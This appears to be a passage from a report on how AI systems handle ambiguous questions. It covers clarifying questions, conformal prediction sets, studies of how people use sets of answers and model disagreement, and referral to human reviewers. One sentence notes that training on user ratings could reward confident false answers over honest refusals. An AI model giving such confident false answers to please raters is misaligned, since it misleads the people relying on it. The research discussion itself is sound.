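How much harm a flag removes depends on what happens next, so each possible response has its own *e* and *c*. A clarifying question has a low *c*, and it works well if the user knows the missing fact. But the pensioner in the heating grant example doesn't know how the council reads its rule, so asking them has an *e* of zero, and no value of *p* would justify it.

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied how a system can ask for clarification only when it will help. A clarifying question is wasted if the system would have guessed the user's meaning without it, or wouldn't know the answer even after the user explained. When GPT-3 received a clarification for every question in one general-knowledge set, its accuracy rose only from 52% to 62%. When the scoring gave every possible meaning equal weight, instead of giving the usual ones more, accuracy rose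 from 23% to 41%. Users who mean something unusual therefore have more to gain from being asked.

Intent-Sim has the model write one clarifying question and then answer it ten times as the user might. The score is the semantic entropy of those answers. In the paper's example, a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the simulated users mean awards she won and 20% mean nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.50. A higher score means no single meaning dominates, so asking the clarifying question is more likely to be useful.

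Zhang and Choi then limited how often the system could ask. When GPT-3 could ask about only 30% of the general-knowledge items, using Intent-Sim to choose them gave 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them, whereas choosing at random would give 30%. Choosing by the spread of GPT-3's ordinary answers did equally well on these items. Intent-Sim ranked cases better than the three other methods in four of six combinations of model and task, but its AUROC across all six ranged only from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.63.

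These models are several years old, and the clarifications were better than a real system could expect. GPT-3.5 was given the possible meanings when it wrote the questions, and the simulated user always gave a relevant reply. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, a newer method that estimates how much each answer would improve the result. On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied users' preferences 13% to 15% better than a model trained to ask questions, and asked a fifth as many. By its estimates, asking first wasn't always efficient when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards. Relying on later corrections suits tasks like laying a table better than decisions like refusing a grant, because a claimant who never hears of the second reading has no reason to ask for a correction.

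### Returning a set of answers

When the user can't resolve the ambiguity, the system can give several answers. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing which ones to include, so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate. It needs a classifier that scores every possible answer, and some cases with known answers that the classifier hasn't trained on. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, it works like this:

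1. Record the score that the classifier gave to the right answer in each case.
2. Use the tenth-lowest of these 99 scores as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, return every answer that scores at least as high as the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same mix as the other 99, its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the cut-off. This guarantee holds for any classifier, although a bad one will need larger sets.

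The "known answers" are often majority votes. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, point out that the guarantee then covers only the majority's answer. If a panel splits 60–40, a set with just the majority's answer counts as a full success, although it leaves out the answer 40% of the panel gave. They propose Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which draws several labels for each known case in proportion to the experts' opinions and uses all of them to set the cut-off.

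They tested it on photographs of 1,949 skin cases, with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible in each case. A dermatologist's first choice got a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. For each case, the researchers added up the weights for each condition and rescaled the totals to sum to 100%. For example, if one dermatologist ranks eczema above psoriasis and another lists only psoriasis, eczema gets 1 and psoriasis gets 1.5, which become 40% and 60%.

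The target coverage was 73%, chosen to roughly match how often a classifier's top three conditions included the experts' leading diagnosis. With the cut-off set from the leading diagnoses alone, the sets covered only 62% of the experts' weighted opinions. Drawing ten labels per case raised average coverage to 73%, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. However, Stutz and colleagues show a case in which the smaller set could leave out melanoma, a dangerous cancer that experts had included.

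The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. For a target coverage of 1 − α, drawing several labels per case guarantees only 1 − 2α, which is 46% when the target is 73%. Drawing one label restores the full guarantee, but coverage then varies more depending on which labels are drawn. Stutz and colleagues also give a version that nearly restores the full guarantee by setting aside some of the known cases, and *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes another method with the full guarantee.

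Sets of answers can meet a coverage target without containing every valid answer. If benefits officers split 80–20 on every claim, sets with only the majority's answer cover 80% of the officers' opinions, so they meet a 73% target without showing the second answer. A 90% target would require the second answer on only half of the claims. Coverage is also an average over all cases, and can be much lower on the hardest ones.

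### Why a large set may mean ignorance

A large set is an unreliable flag for ambiguity because the method adds answers when no single one stands out, which can also happen when the classifier is poor. A classifier that had learned nothing about skin would give all 419 conditions the same score, so its set would contain every one of them, even for a rash that any dermatologist could name. Stutz and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with images of one or two overlaid digits. The digits in each image were known, but the classifier was poor, so it needed rather large sets to reach its target.

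Researchers disagree somewhat about what set size measures. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) says it should mainly reflect ambiguity in the data, but notes that nobody has formalised the connection. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that the method usually relies on classifiers that can't represent their own lack of knowledge. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, compare two ways of running the method, one of which retrains the model with the extra cases, and show that the difference in set size is directly connected to the model's lack of knowledge. A tester might be able to use that difference to separate lack of knowledge from ambiguity, which can't be done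 from the size of a single set.

### How people use sets and disagreements

Most experiments on how people respond to several answers use questions with one right answer, so they measure whether people find it. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in briefly shown photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some got no help, some got the model's top three answers, and some got a conformal set. People with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59%, compared with 55% for people given the top three answers.

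The advantage came mostly from small sets, especially those with a single answer. When the researchers increased the average size of the emotion sets from 2.49 to 2.77, accuracy fell to 57%. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was right more often than people who had help. These results support using a set to narrow a search, but they don't show how someone would choose between two defensible answers.

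A set of answers gives little help with that choice. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that a set doesn't show how credible each answer is, so there is no single best way to use it. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome can prepare for every answer in the set, but that may be a poor strategy for people with other aims. The researchers also warn that people misread the coverage rate as applying to the particular set they see. A full flag avoids some of these problems because it includes the reason the answers differ.

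Disagreement can also make people rely less on AI advice, for better or worse. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AI models. Each model was right 70% of the time. These are the results for the income task with three models:

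| What people did | All three models agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own right answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |
| Switched to the right answer when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |

One dissenting model made people much better at resisting bad advice and much worse at accepting good advice. With five models, advice improved accuracy after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split, and some participants said that disagreement confused them. A 3–2 majority was probably also right less often, so people would have gained less by following it.

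The absence of a flag affects people too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that showed separate results for different kinds of data. Participants found it reassuring when those results agreed, even though the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not they did. If users come to expect flags, they may take an unflagged answer to an ambiguous question as a sign that the question is settled. A system that misses half of the ambiguous cases could then mislead some users more than one that never flags ambiguity.

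People may also dislike being told about a conflict. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 replies each. Some replies were true and some false, and most participants also saw a few refusals. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason, such as "I found conflicting information", raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance.

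These refusals didn't name the conflicting answers, and people might be happier with a full flag that also recommends one of them. The study measured satisfaction and not decisions, so it can't show whether the explained refusals helped people decide better. It does suggest that training models on user ratings could reward a confident false answer over an honest refusal.

### Referring the case to someone who can decide

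Referral takes more effort than asking a question or returning a set of answers, and using an expert doesn't guarantee that the review will work. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, cites hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so patients' outcomes didn't change. The opposite failure is also possible, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In both situations *e* would be low, even though a qualified person had looked at the case. It might help to show the reviewer both readings and the reason they conflict before revealing which one the system ranks higher.

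The reviewer also needs suitable options. In Zahweh and colleagues' system, the user sees both conflicting passages with the model's reasoning, and can keep the old one, keep the new one, write a replacement, or keep both. Keeping both suits unresolved ambiguity, where deleting one passage would hide a valid answer. The system gives passages kept together a shared tag, so it can warn later users about the conflict without detecting it again.

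In one test of that system, the check flagged 173 items for review from 860 passages, and only seven were false alarms. With the check, the system retrieved an altered passage for 18% of affected questions, down from 85%. But the "user" was a program that always resolved real conflicts correctly, which amounts to assuming that *e* is 1 for every conflict the system catches. The conflicts were also factual, so each had a correct resolution.

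Expertise can't reveal which reading of "live alone" is correct for the heating grant, so the reviewer needs the authority to choose one. An ordinary benefits officer can decide the pensioner's claim, but the next officer may read the rule differently. A manager who can set the council's policy could adopt one reading for everyone, so a single review would settle many later claims that depend on the same phrase. This works only if the flag reaches the manager with both readings attached. Simply passing the case on, as the agents handling return requests did in 16% of conversations, doesn't ensure that.
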